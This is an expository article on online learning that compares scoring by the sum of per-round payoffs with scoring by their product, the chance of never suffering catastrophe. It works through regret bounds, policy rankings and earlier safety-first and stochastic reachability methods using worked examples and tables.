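# Maximizing the probability of never suffering catastrophe: multiplicative objectives and additive regret

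## What it means to multiply the chances of surviving each round

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that deals with repeated decisions. A learner acts, receives some information about the result and acts again. Every decision counts toward its score, including early mistakes, because there is no separate training period. The score is usually the sum of the payoffs from each decision. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) lists predicting clicks on web banners among the uses of the theory. A sum suits that problem well because a learner whose banner is ignored loses only one click and may make up for it with the next visitor.

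Other losses cannot be recovered. A surgical robot that kills a patient cannot make up for it by operating well on the next one. A different score for such problems multiplies the chances of avoiding disaster at each step, which gives the chance that disaster never happens. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model of learning around that product. They use the word "catastrophe" for any harm that later rounds cannot repair, including accidents with autonomous weapons, serious medical errors, robotic vehicle crashes and discriminatory sentencing in court.

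### Rounds, inputs, actions and payoffs

A driverless car's work can be divided into rounds of, say, one mile each, numbered from 1 to T. In each round the car's software receives an input (what the cameras and other sensors register about the road) and chooses an action from a finite list, such as holding speed, braking or changing lane. The action produces a numerical payoff. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible input. A learner may change its policy from round to round as it receives more information.

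T can be very large. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its fleet had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to the French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Clubic). If each mile counts as one round, the fleet has completed 271.3 million rounds.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes the textbook version of the problem. In each round, a learner chooses one of k actions, whose payoffs lie between zero and a fixed ceiling, and then sees what every action would have earned. The goal is to find guarantees that hold even if an adversary chooses the payoffs, so the theory does not assume that payoffs follow a stable statistical pattern.

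Hartline also calls the classical model "stateless", because an action affects the payoff of its own round but not of later ones. The product objective accounts for irreversible harm, such as a crash in round 40 that affects round 41, through the scoring. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and these payoffs are multiplied, so a low factor stays in the product whatever the later factors are.

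If payoffs are probabilities, they are hard to observe in practice. Someone who watches a car drive a mile without crashing still can't tell whether the chance of a crash was one in a thousand or one in a billion. Plaut and colleagues therefore drop the standard assumption that the learner sees its payoffs.

### Why the product is the chance of never suffering catastrophe

Let p(t) stand for the per-round survival probability in round t: the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The per-round risk, r(t), is 1 − p(t). The overall survival probability is then

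p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T).

The derivation needs only one fact about probability. The chance that two events both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The chance of getting through rounds 1 and 2 safely is therefore p(1) × p(2). If we treat surviving both rounds as a single event, the same fact gives p(1) × p(2) × p(3) for the first three rounds, and continuing to round T gives the whole product. Probability textbooks call this the chain rule.

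The formula holds even when the rounds are dependent, because each factor is the probability of surviving a round given what happened in earlier rounds. The rounds must be independent only if the probabilities ignore what happened in other rounds.

Suppose that ten cars in every hundred leave the factory with faulty brakes, and nobody can tell which. A car with sound brakes never crashes, while a car with faulty brakes has an even chance of crashing on each trip. On the first trip five cars in a hundred crash, so p(1) is 0.95. The 95 survivors are slightly safer as a group than the original hundred, because only five of them have faulty brakes. On the second trip 2.5 of the 95 crash on average, so p(2) is about 0.974. The product is 0.925, which matches the 90 sound cars and, on average, 2.5 faulty ones that remain. Multiplying 0.95 by itself would give 0.9025, which is too low because surviving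 the first trip is evidence that a car's brakes are sound.

Medical statisticians have long used the same formula. In *Survival prediction models*, Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) divide a patient's follow-up into intervals and estimate the chance of death or relapse in each interval among patients who have reached its start. Subtracting that chance from one gives the conditional probability of surviving the interval, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of surviving past a given date. A patient who dies or relapses in the third interval contributes three rows of data and none afterwards. Suresh and colleagues note that they do not assume a patient's intervals are independent, even though their formula has the same form as one for independent trials. Plaut and colleagues likewise note that they do not assume independence between rounds of learning, and add that payoffs no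 longer matter after a catastrophe.

If the inputs or the learner's choices are random, the product varies from run to run, and the quantity of interest is its expected value.

The total risk, r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T), is often easier to work with. The chance of catastrophe never exceeds this sum and is close to it when the sum is small. For example, a total risk of 0.01 spread over many rounds gives a chance of catastrophe of about 0.00995. When the sum is larger, the chance of catastrophe can be well below it. If every per-round risk is small, the overall survival probability is close to e raised to the power of minus the total risk. Suppose that each mile carried a risk of one in 100 million, roughly the rate of deaths per mile on American roads in 2013. This figure is for human drivers and is not an estimate for Waymo. Over 271.3 million miles, the total risk would be about 2.7, which is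 more than 1 and so cannot be a probability, and the overall survival probability would be about 6.6%.

### Comparators and regret

A raw score is a poor measure of how well a learner has done, because some sequences of inputs are harder than others. Orabona illustrates this with a game in which an adversary picks a secret number between 0 and 1 each round, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the square of the error. If the numbers came from a fixed distribution, even a player who knew that distribution would have an average loss per round equal to its variance. A fair measure subtracts this unavoidable loss. When the numbers follow no distribution, we can instead subtract the total loss of the best single guess in hindsight from the player's total loss, and the difference is the player's regret.

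Orabona traces the idea of regret to a 1951 review by the statistician Leonard Savage and the name, apparently, to John Milnor in the same year. Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion".

The policy on the other side of the subtraction is the comparator. Its choice is up to the theorist. Hartline uses the best fixed action in hindsight, Orabona allows an arbitrary fixed competitor, and Plaut and colleagues use the policy of a mentor, a supervisor whom the learner can ask which action to take. Write q(t) for the comparator's per-round survival probability on the same input that the learner faced in round t. Regret then has three forms:

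- Additive regret: [q(1) + … + q(T)] − [p(1) + … + p(T)].
- Multiplicative regret as a difference: [q(1) × … × q(T)] − [p(1) × … × p(T)].
- Multiplicative regret as a difference of logarithms: log[q(1) × … × q(T)] − log[p(1) × … × p(T)].

With payoffs of this kind, additive regret is the learner's total risk minus the comparator's. The logarithmic form is also a sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With natural logarithms, a logarithmic regret of R means that the learner's overall survival probability is the comparator's multiplied by e to the power −R. A logarithmic regret of 0.01 leaves the learner with about 99% of the comparator's chance of survival.

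Plaut and colleagues used the plain difference in an earlier version of their paper, but had switched to logarithms by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025, slides). The logarithmic form is stricter. Whenever the learner does no better than the comparator, the gap between the logarithms is at least as large as the gap between the probabilities, so a bound on the first also bounds the second. But a small gap between the probabilities does not guarantee a small gap between the logarithms when the comparator itself is unlikely to survive. If the comparator survives with probability one in a thousand and the learner with probability one in a million, the plain difference is below 0.001, but the logarithmic regret is about 6.9 because the learner is a thousand times less likely to survive.

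### Averages that vanish and totals that vanish

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average per round goes to zero. Orabona calls an algorithm "no-regret" if it guarantees at most sublinear regret against every fixed comparator. Despite the name, such an algorithm's total regret may grow without limit.

Two standard bounds illustrate this. In the guessing game, a player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, which is about 59 after a million rounds. For the problem with k actions, Hartline's bound on the average regret of the well-known exponential weights algorithm shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.003 per round, or about 3,000 in total.

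Subconstant regret is a stronger requirement because the total regret itself must go to zero as T grows. The table shows how four possible totals behave.

| Total regret | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Does the average vanish? | Does the total vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| ln T | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | Yes | No |
| Constant (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
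| 1/T | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | Yes | Yes |

The columns describe separate runs of different lengths. The total can be smaller for a longer run because a learner that knows the length in advance can take more care in every round than it would in a short run. A subconstant guarantee means that this extra care more than offsets the extra rounds. Within a single run, the total falls only if the learner outperforms the comparator in some rounds.

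Whether to add or multiply payoffs is a separate choice from whether to require the average regret or the total regret to vanish. Standard online learning adds payoffs and requires the average to vanish. Multiplying payoffs while requiring only a vanishing average gives a weak guarantee. If the logarithmic regret after T rounds is ln T, the average goes to zero as T grows, yet the learner's probability of surviving every round is the comparator's divided by T. After a million rounds, the average regret is about 0.000014, but the learner is only one millionth as likely as the comparator to have survived.

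One can instead add payoffs and require total regret to go to zero. Against a comparator that never risks catastrophe, additive regret is the learner's total risk. The chance of catastrophe cannot exceed that total, so it also goes to zero, even without multiplying payoffs. Plaut and colleagues multiply payoffs and also require total regret to go to zero. The follow-up paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) keeps both requirements, on the ground that the total chance of catastrophe should go to zero, not only the average.

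## How the sum and the product rank policies differently

Suppose that a task lasts 100 rounds and that there are four policies to choose from.

- Policy A carries a 10% risk of catastrophe in round 1 and no risk afterwards.
- Policy B carries no risk until round 100, when the risk is 20%.
- Policy C is perfectly safe in 99 rounds and certain to cause catastrophe in the remaining one.
- Policy D carries a 2% risk in every round.

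The table gives the sum and the product of each policy's per-round survival probabilities.

| Policy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 99 | 0 |
| D | 98 | about 0.13 |

Both scores rank A first and B second, but they order C and D differently. C has the higher sum even though it never completes the task. D has the higher product because it survives all 100 rounds in about 13% of runs.

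C's higher sum would be a good reason to choose it if catastrophes were repairable. If a mechanic replaced the car after every crash and the trip went on with the same risks, the total risk (100 minus the sum) would be the average number of crashes per run, which is one for C and two for D. Every run under C has exactly one crash. Under D, if the rounds are independent, about 13% of runs have no crash, 27% have one and 60% have two or more. The repeated crashes raise D's average, but they can't happen if the first crash is final. The product is the probability that a run has no crash.

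Some irreversible harms fit the additive count. For example, a surgical robot that kills one patient may later kill another. If the hospital keeps using the robot, on average C leads to one death and D to two, so there is a good case for choosing C. The product is the better score when later rounds stop mattering after the first catastrophe.

### Why concentrated risk lowers the product

C puts all its risk in one round, while D spreads its risk evenly. The sum depends only on the total risk, but the product also depends on how that risk is distributed. Here are four ways to distribute a total risk of 1 over 100 rounds, each with a sum of 99.

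| Distribution of the risk | Product |
|---|---|
| One round at 100% | 0 |
| Two rounds at 50% | 0.25 |
| Ten rounds at 10% | 0.349 |
| A hundred rounds at 1% | 0.366 |

The general rule is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The arithmetic mean of T numbers is their sum divided by T, and the geometric mean is the T-th root of their product. For nonnegative numbers, the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. Both means are 0.98 for policy D, while policy C has an arithmetic mean of 0.99 and a geometric mean of 0.

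For a given sum, the product of the survival probabilities is largest when they are all equal. With two rounds, we can write the probabilities as m + d and m − d, where m is their average. Their sum is 2m, and their product is m² − d², which is largest when d is zero. With T rounds, we can pick one probability above the average and one below it, and move both toward the average by the same amount until one of them reaches it. This keeps the sum the same and does not lower the product. After at most T − 1 such steps every probability equals the average, so the product of the equal probabilities is at least as large as the original product.

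When we take the logarithm of the product, a round with risk r subtracts −ln(1 − r) from a perfect score of zero. The same round subtracts only r from the additive score.

| Risk in the round | Additive cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01005 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The logarithm is concave, so its slope gets steeper as the survival probability falls. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the logarithm by about 0.01. A drop from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the sum by the same amount as the first drop, but it lowers the logarithm by 0.69 because it halves the chance of surviving the whole task.

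The two rankings can also disagree when no catastrophe is certain. For example, one policy might take a 50% risk in one round and no risk in the other 99, while another takes a 0.6% risk in each of the 100 rounds. The first policy has the higher sum (99.5 versus 99.4), but the second has the higher product (about 0.548 versus 0.5).

### The range of survival probabilities for a given total risk

How far can the product vary if we know only the total risk? Writing exp(x) for e raised to the power x, the answer is

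1 − total risk ≤ overall survival probability ≤ exp(−total risk).

To prove the lower bound, let P be the chance of surviving all the rounds so far. A risk of r in the next round reduces P to P × (1 − r), which is a loss of P × r. Since P is at most 1, the loss is at most r. P starts at 1, and its losses over all the rounds add up to at most the total risk, so the chance of surviving every round is at least 1 minus the total risk.

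The upper bound holds because 1 − r is never greater than exp(−r). The curve exp(−r) touches the straight line 1 − r at r = 0 and bends upward on both sides, so it never falls below the line. Each factor in the product is therefore at most exp(−r(t)). Multiplying these bounds adds their exponents, so the product is at most exp(−total risk).

| Total risk | Lowest possible survival probability | Upper bound |
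|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99005 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.135 |

The products for Policies A and B equal the lower bound because all their risk falls in one round. Policy D's product, 0.1326, is just under its upper bound of 0.1353. Splitting the same total risk over enough rounds would bring the product as close to the upper bound as we like. Once the total risk exceeds 1, the lower bound, 1 − total risk, is negative and therefore uninformative.

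These bounds show when the two rankings must agree. If one policy has a total risk of 0.1, its survival probability is at least 0.9, however it distributes the risk. A second policy must do worse if its total risk exceeds about 0.105, because exp(−total risk) is then below 0.9. Only policies with total risks between 0.1 and 0.105 could have a lower sum than the first policy but a higher product. If the first policy's total risk is 0.5, that range runs from 0.5 to 0.693. If it is 1 or more, the range has no upper limit. Policy C, for example, has a lower product than any policy that avoids certain catastrophe, however high the other policy's total risk is.

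### When every single risk is small

Another condition for agreement limits the risk in each round but not the total. If no single risk exceeds 1%, then

total risk ≤ −ln(overall survival probability) ≤ total risk ÷ 0.99.

Taking logarithms of the upper bound above gives the left side. For the right side, we use ln a ≤ a − 1, which holds for every positive a. With a = 1/(1 − r), this gives −ln(1 − r) ≤ r/(1 − r). When r is at most 0.01, the denominator is at least 0.99, so −ln(1 − r) is at most r/0.99 for each round. Summing over the rounds completes the proof.

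The negative logarithm of a policy's product is therefore within about 1% of its total risk. (The gap is actually at most about 0.5%, because −ln(0.99) is about 0.01005.) If two policies both respect the limit and their total risks differ by more than about 1%, the sum and the product must rank them the same way. This is true whether the total risk is 0.05 or 5.

The sum and the product can still rank two nearly tied policies differently, but the differences are tiny. Suppose one policy has a 1% risk in each of 50 rounds and no risk in the other 50, and another has a 0.501% risk in all 100. The total risks are 0.5 and 0.501, so the first policy has the higher sum of per-round survival probabilities. The probabilities of surviving all 100 rounds are about 60.50% and 60.52%, so the second has the higher product, though few people would care about a difference this small.

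Plaut and colleagues prove a more general relation between the two kinds of regret. If the mentor is at least as safe as the learner in every round, logarithmic regret is at least the additive regret and at most the additive regret divided by the learner's lowest per-round survival probability. When the mentor never risks catastrophe, additive regret is the learner's total risk, which gives the result above. If the learner's lowest survival probability is 0.5, logarithmic regret is at most twice additive regret. If it is zero, as under policy C, a bound on additive regret does not bound logarithmic regret.

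The condition on the mentor matters for both halves of this relation, although the published lemma attaches it only to the first. Suppose the mentor survives two rounds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and the learner survives them with probabilities 1 and 0.5. Both sums are 1.5, so additive regret is zero, and dividing it by 0.5 still gives zero. But the products are 0.54 and 0.5, so logarithmic regret is about 0.077. This cannot happen with a perfectly safe mentor, because no learner can be safer in any round.

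Engineers have long relied on the agreement between sums and products at low risk. In fault-tree analysis, they identify the combinations of component failures that would bring down a system and calculate the probability that at least one of them occurs. The rare-event approximation is a quick method that adds the probabilities of the combinations. A more careful method multiplies the probabilities that each combination does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. In *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, Collet (1996) found the approximation accurate when all the basic events have low probabilities, and judged the improvement from the other method negligible.

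The number of events also matters when the goal is to estimate the probability itself and not only to rank policies. If 200 independent events each have a probability of 1%, their probabilities sum to 2, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 87%.

The sum can rank policies with small per-round risks correctly even when none of them is safe. A policy with a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe in each of a million rounds scores 99.999% of the highest possible sum, but its chance of surviving every round is about one in 22,000.

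### Counting the rounds survived

It would be wrong to conclude that no sum can account for irreversible loss. Suppose that the learner earns one point for each round it completes, and that a catastrophe ends the game, so that the round in which it happens and all later rounds earn nothing. The points are added, as in standard online learning. The average score over many runs is the expected number of rounds survived:

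p(1) + p(1) × p(2) + … + p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T).

The expected number of rounds completed is the sum, over all 100 rounds, of the probability that the learner survives through that round. Under policy A, the learner survives round 1 with probability 0.9 and faces no further risk, so every term is 0.9 and the total is 90. Under policy B, the learner faces no risk until round 100, which it survives with probability 0.8, so the first 99 terms are 1, the last is 0.8, and the total is 99.8. B therefore has the higher expected number of rounds completed, although A has both the higher sum of per-round survival probabilities and the higher product.

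A's early risk lowers its score a lot here because a catastrophe in round 1 loses 100 points. In the plain sum of per-round survival probabilities, A loses only 0.1, because rounds 2 to 100 each contribute a full point even though one run in ten never reaches them. The plain sum doesn't account for irreversibility because it scores each round as if play had continued up to that point. Multiplying each round's payoff by the chance of reaching that round fixes this, and the score is still a sum. Reliability engineers make a similar distinction when they quote a mean time between failures for repairable equipment and a mean time to failure for equipment that can't be repaired.

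Expected rounds survived is still a poor substitute for the chance of never suffering catastrophe, because it barely penalizes late catastrophes. Over 100 rounds, a policy that is certain to cause catastrophe in round 100 survives an expected 99 rounds, while one with a 2% risk in round 1 and no risk afterwards survives an expected 98. The first policy therefore ranks higher, even though the second avoids catastrophe 98% of the time and the first never does.

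The comparison between C and D also depends on timing. D completes about 42.5 rounds in expectation. C completes from 0 to 99 rounds, depending on when its fatal round comes, and it scores higher than D if the fatal round is round 44 or later. The plain sum and the product, however, don't depend on the order of the rounds.

Two policies that survive the same number of rounds on average can have very different chances of surviving every round. Like D, a policy with a 57.5% risk in round 1 and none afterwards survives 42.5 rounds on average. Its runs either end in round 1 or last to the end, so its overall survival probability is 0.425, about three times that of D.

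The expected number of rounds survived can distinguish between policies that the product ranks equally. Every policy that is certain to cause catastrophe has a product of zero, whether the catastrophe comes in round 1 or round 100. If the task cannot be done safely, maximizing the expected number of rounds survived therefore favors delaying the catastrophe, while maximizing the product does not.

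We can also obtain the product from an additive score by changing when the points are awarded. If the learner earns only a single point, for being free of catastrophe after round T, its expected score is the overall survival probability. We can also combine the two scores by awarding one point per completed round plus a bonus for surviving to the end. A's expected score is then 90 plus 0.9 times the bonus, and B's is 99.8 plus 0.8 times the bonus. A does better once the bonus exceeds 98 points, which is almost as much as the learner can earn from all the rounds.

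### When the payoffs are rewards

In all these examples, payoffs measured only survival, so no round could earn more than one point. In most applications of online learning and related fields, payoffs are rewards such as money, clicks or completed deliveries. These rewards can be very large, and they have no natural connection to the risk taken to earn them.

The sum and the product can rank policies differently even if a catastrophe cancels all later payoffs. Suppose a safe policy earns 1 unit in each of 100 rounds. A risky policy begins with a gamble that either causes a catastrophe, in which case it earns nothing, or raises its earnings to 10 units in every round. If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, the risky policy earns 500 units on average, against 100 for the safe one. It has the higher expected sum at any risk below 90%, or below 99.9% if the gamble raises earnings a thousandfold.

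The sum correctly accounts for the irreversible loss in this example, since a learner that suffers a catastrophe in round 1 loses everything it could have earned. It still ranks the gamble higher because the gains in successful runs outweigh the losses in failed ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the catastrophe is. An investor with many small ventures may reasonably accept a 90% chance that each one fails, but few people would accept a 90% chance of a patient's death in return for a tenfold increase in a hospital's income. A designer who wants to prevent such trades has to change the objective, for example by adding a penalty for catastrophe or a limit on its probability.

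Survival probabilities never exceed 1, so a later round can never raise their product. Multiplying rewards is not enough by itself, because the result is not a probability and a factor above 1 in a good round can make up for a factor below 1 in a bad one.

That product does not measure reward. A driverless car that never leaves its garage has an overall survival probability close to 1 but is useless. Plaut and colleagues' main results concern only the avoidance of catastrophe. At the end of the paper, they turn to Markov decision processes, models in which an action can change the situations the learner meets later. They note that in this setting a learner with a single attempt and irreversible actions must earn high reward as well as avoid catastrophe. They leave open whether any algorithm can do so with both its regret and its number of queries growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

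## Minimizing the chance of disaster when the risks are known, 1952 to 2010

Economists and engineers tried to minimize the chance of disaster long before anyone treated it as a learning problem. In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the British economist A. D. Roy advised investors to decide what return would count as a disaster, then choose the portfolio least likely to fall below it. Roy considered a single investment period, as *Risks and Rewards Minimizing Shortfall Probability* notes, so his rule involved no product of probabilities. Control theorists later pursued the same aim in tasks with many steps.

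### Roy's safety-first rule

Investors rarely know the full distribution of a portfolio's return, but they may have good estimates of its mean, m, and standard deviation, σ. Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Under this inequality, the chance that the return differs from m by at least k, in either direction, is at most σ²/k².

Let d be the disaster level, and suppose that m is above it. A return at or below d is at least m − d away from the mean, so

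chance of disaster ≤ σ² ÷ (m − d)².

Minimizing this ceiling is the same as maximizing (m − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the disaster level. The following example applies the rule to two funds, counting a loss of 10% as a disaster.

| | Mean return | Standard deviation | (m − d)/σ | Ceiling on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond fund | 5% | 5% | 3 | 11.1% |
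| Share fund | 12% | 20% | 1.1 | 82.6% |

An investor who maximizes expected return buys the share fund, while one who follows Roy's rule buys the bond fund. If the two funds' returns are uncorrelated, an investor who follows the rule and can hold both puts about 8% of the money in shares, which lowers the ceiling to 9.8%. A small holding of a risky asset can make a portfolio safer because the two funds seldom do badly together.

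If returns are normally distributed, the ratio ranks portfolios by their actual chances of disaster, which are about 0.13% for the bond fund and 13.6% for the share fund. For other distributions the ranking can be wrong. For example, a third fund that returns either 0% or 40%, with equal probability, can never lose money, but its ratio is only 1.5, so the rule ranks it below the bond fund.

Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio Selection with Limited Downside Risk*, recall that economists once regarded safety-first as impractical. One reason was that when the disaster level is below the return on a riskless asset, an investor who holds only that asset has no chance of disaster, so no other portfolio can do better by Roy's criterion, however high its expected return.

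### The chance of staying in a safe set

Roy's investor chooses once, but the controller of a machine chooses repeatedly, and each action can change the later risks. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) showed how to minimize the chance of disaster over such a series of choices. It developed an approach from an earlier conference paper, *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. A hybrid system's state has a part that switches, such as which heater is on, and a part that varies continuously, such as the temperature of a room.

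The designer specifies a safe set of states, and a run fails if it ever leaves that set. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is in the safe set and 0 otherwise. If the states visited are s(0), s(1), …, s(T), the product of their indicators is 1 for a run that stays safe throughout and 0 for a run that leaves even once. The average of this product over all possible runs is therefore the overall survival probability:

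E[I(s(0)) × I(s(1)) × … × I(s(T))].

The multiplication has to come before the averaging, because multiplying the separate averages would ignore the dependence between one state and the next. Squaring 0.95 in the example of the cars with faulty brakes is the same mistake.

To find the safest policy, Abate and colleagues work backward from the end. Let V(t, s) be the highest achievable chance of staying safe from time t to time T, starting in state s. Then

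V(T, s) = I(s),

V(t, s) = I(s) × max over actions a of [sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(t + 1, s′)],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. When the state varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Each step uses only values that the previous step of the calculation has produced. The past does not affect the choice, because every earlier factor is 1 if the run is still safe. Abate and colleagues prove that a policy achieving the maximum always exists when the number of possible actions is finite.

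A small example shows the recursion at work. A patient is well, ill or dead, and each month a doctor either waits or operates.

- If the doctor waits, a well patient stays well with probability 0.8 and falls ill with probability 0.2. An ill patient stays ill with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1.
- If the doctor operates, the patient dies with probability 0.15 and is otherwise well the next month, whether or not the patient was ill before.

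The safe set consists of the two living states. With no months left, both have a value of 1 and death has a value of 0. The table gives the chance of surviving to the end for each action, assuming the doctor chooses the best action in every later month.

| Months left | Well, wait | Well, operate | Ill, wait | Ill, operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
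| 3 | 0.954 | 0.833 | 0.765 | 0.833 |

With two months left, for example, waiting gives a well patient a chance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Operating on an ill patient with three months left gives 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.833.

Waiting is always best for a well patient. For an ill patient, operating is best with two or three months left, even though its immediate risk is higher than that of waiting. A doctor who always chose the action with the lower immediate risk would never operate, so a patient who started ill would survive three months with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Minimizing the risk in each round separately therefore does not always maximize the chance of surviving them all.

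Abate and colleagues applied the recursion to two rooms with heaters that could not run at the same time. Each room had to stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours while it was 6 °C outside. The controller chose an action every ten minutes. A command to switch had an 80% chance of working, a 10% chance of leaving the system as it was, and a 10% chance of sending it to the wrong setting.

From some starting temperatures, the best policy kept both rooms in range with a probability of at least 97%. The sample runs that failed had started with temperatures close to the edge of the range. The best action in a given state hardly changed over the ten hours, except in the last few steps. Similarly, in the patient example, the doctor should stop operating only in the final month. These late changes make sense only if nothing after the final step matters.

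### One payoff at the end

Death is an absorbing state, meaning one that the patient can never leave. If a model has an absorbing failure state, the single point for avoiding catastrophe depends only on the final state. Working backward from that reward gives exactly the numbers in the table.

A room that gets too cold can warm up again, so the heating model has no natural absorbing state. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases by adding a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 if the system is safe, drops to 0 when the system first leaves the safe set and stays at 0. Its final value equals the product of the indicators.

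Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, count failures instead of successes. In their model, a system that enters an error state then moves to an added absorbing state, at a cost of 1. A run can incur this cost only once, so its total cost is 0 or 1, and the expected total is the probability of catastrophe.

Standard methods for optimizing a sum can therefore optimize the product too, once the state records whether a catastrophe has happened.

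The same approach works for tasks that have a goal as well as a danger to avoid. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, maximize the chance of reaching a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with examples from fisheries and finance. In one version, the system may reach the target at any time before the deadline, and the score is a sum of products, one for each possible time of first arrival. At most one of these products equals 1 in any run. In the other version, the system must be in the target set at the deadline, and the score is a single product.

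The best policy depends heavily on the target. If the target is for the patient to be well at the deadline, the doctor should operate on a well patient in the last month, because 85% of patients are well after an operation and only 80% after waiting. The operation adds a 15% risk of death to avoid a 20% risk of illness, but it still improves the score because illness and death count equally as failures.

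### Tasks without an end

If every round carries the same risk r, the chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − r) to the power T. For any r above zero, this goes to zero as T grows. Over an infinite horizon, a risk of 0.1 per round and a risk of a billionth per round therefore both give a zero chance of survival. Schmid and colleagues note that the chance of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions about the system, and that this is why controllers for endless tasks often limit the risk at each step instead.

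Survival forever is possible if the risks shrink fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product of the survival probabilities approaches 1/2. But a system that faces the same random shocks every year usually cannot survive forever. *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) gives methods for calculating upper and lower bounds on the chance that a system stays safe for all time.

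The simplest remedy is a finite horizon. Over 1,000 rounds, a risk of a billionth per round gives a survival probability of 0.999999, while a risk of 0.1 gives practically zero. But the choice of horizon can change the best action, as it does for the ill patient. If nobody knows when the task will end, the horizon can be random. With a 1% chance of ending after each safe round, a risk of 0.1 per round gives about a 92% chance of catastrophe before the end, while a risk of a billionth gives a chance of one in ten million.

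Another remedy is to compare how fast the survival probabilities shrink. *EigenSafe* (2025) expresses the chance of surviving t steps under a fixed policy as the same operation applied t times. In a model with finitely many states, the survival probability typically shrinks by nearly the same factor at every step.

For the patient, this factor is 0.9 per month if the doctor always waits. To find the factor x when the doctor operates whenever the patient is ill, let w and i be the chances that a well patient and an ill patient survive the same large number of months. Adding a month multiplies both chances by x, so xw = 0.8w + 0.2i and xi = 0.85w. Together these give x² = 0.8x + 0.17, and x is about 0.974. The chance of surviving forever is zero under both policies, but a patient who starts well has about a 4.6% chance of surviving ten years if the doctor operates and about six in a million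 if the doctor always waits.

However, the rate of decay does not reflect one-off losses. Suppose one policy has a 50% risk at the outset and 0.1% per round afterwards, and another has a steady risk of 0.2% per round. The first has the slower decay, but its probability of having survived remains lower for nearly 700 rounds. A designer who cares about a shorter period should not choose by the rate alone.

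### Penalties and caps

Maximizing only the probability of survival can lead to doing nothing. One way to take reward into account is to subtract a finite penalty for catastrophe from it. Suppose a driverless truck can take a mountain pass, take a valley road or stay in the depot. The pass earns $1,000 per trip with a one in 10,000 risk of a fatal crash. The valley road earns $700 with a one in 40,000 risk. Staying in the depot earns nothing and carries no risk. The table gives the expected earnings minus the expected penalty.

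| Penalty for a crash | Mountain pass | Valley road | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $900 | $675 | $0 |
| $10 million | $0 | $450 | $0 |
| $40 million | −$3,000 | −$300 | $0 |

The best choice changes from the pass to the valley road when the penalty reaches the difference in earnings divided by the difference in risk. That is $300 ÷ 0.000075, or $4 million. At $28 million, the best choice changes again, to keeping the truck in the depot.

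Geibel and Wysotzki object that a designer who sets a penalty for catastrophe doesn't know how large the risk of it will be. They also think it is wrong to count an explosion at a chemical plant as a loss of yield when human lives are at stake. They prefer to maximize reward subject to a cap on the probability of catastrophe.

A cap on risk and a penalty for risk are closely related. If a policy maximizes reward minus penalty × risk, no policy with the same or lower risk can earn more reward, because that other policy would then have a higher penalized score. Geibel and Wysotzki use this link to search for a good policy under a cap. They score policies by ξ × reward − risk, which gives the same ranking as a penalty of 1/ξ. They start with ξ at zero, so that only risk matters, and raise it until the risk exceeds the cap.

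Geibel and Wysotzki tested the method on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow near a target for 16 steps while the level stayed within limits. When they raised the permitted risk of breaking the limits from 10% to 20%, the squared deviation from the target outflow fell from 0.02 to about 0.0076. An older method had squared deviations of 0.0484 and 0.0123 at the same risk levels, but it fixed the outflows in advance, while the new controller could react to the level of the tank. Most of the improvement came from this ability to react, because when the new controller also had to fix its outflows in advance, it did worse than the older method at 10% (0.0622) and only slightly better at 20% (0.0104).

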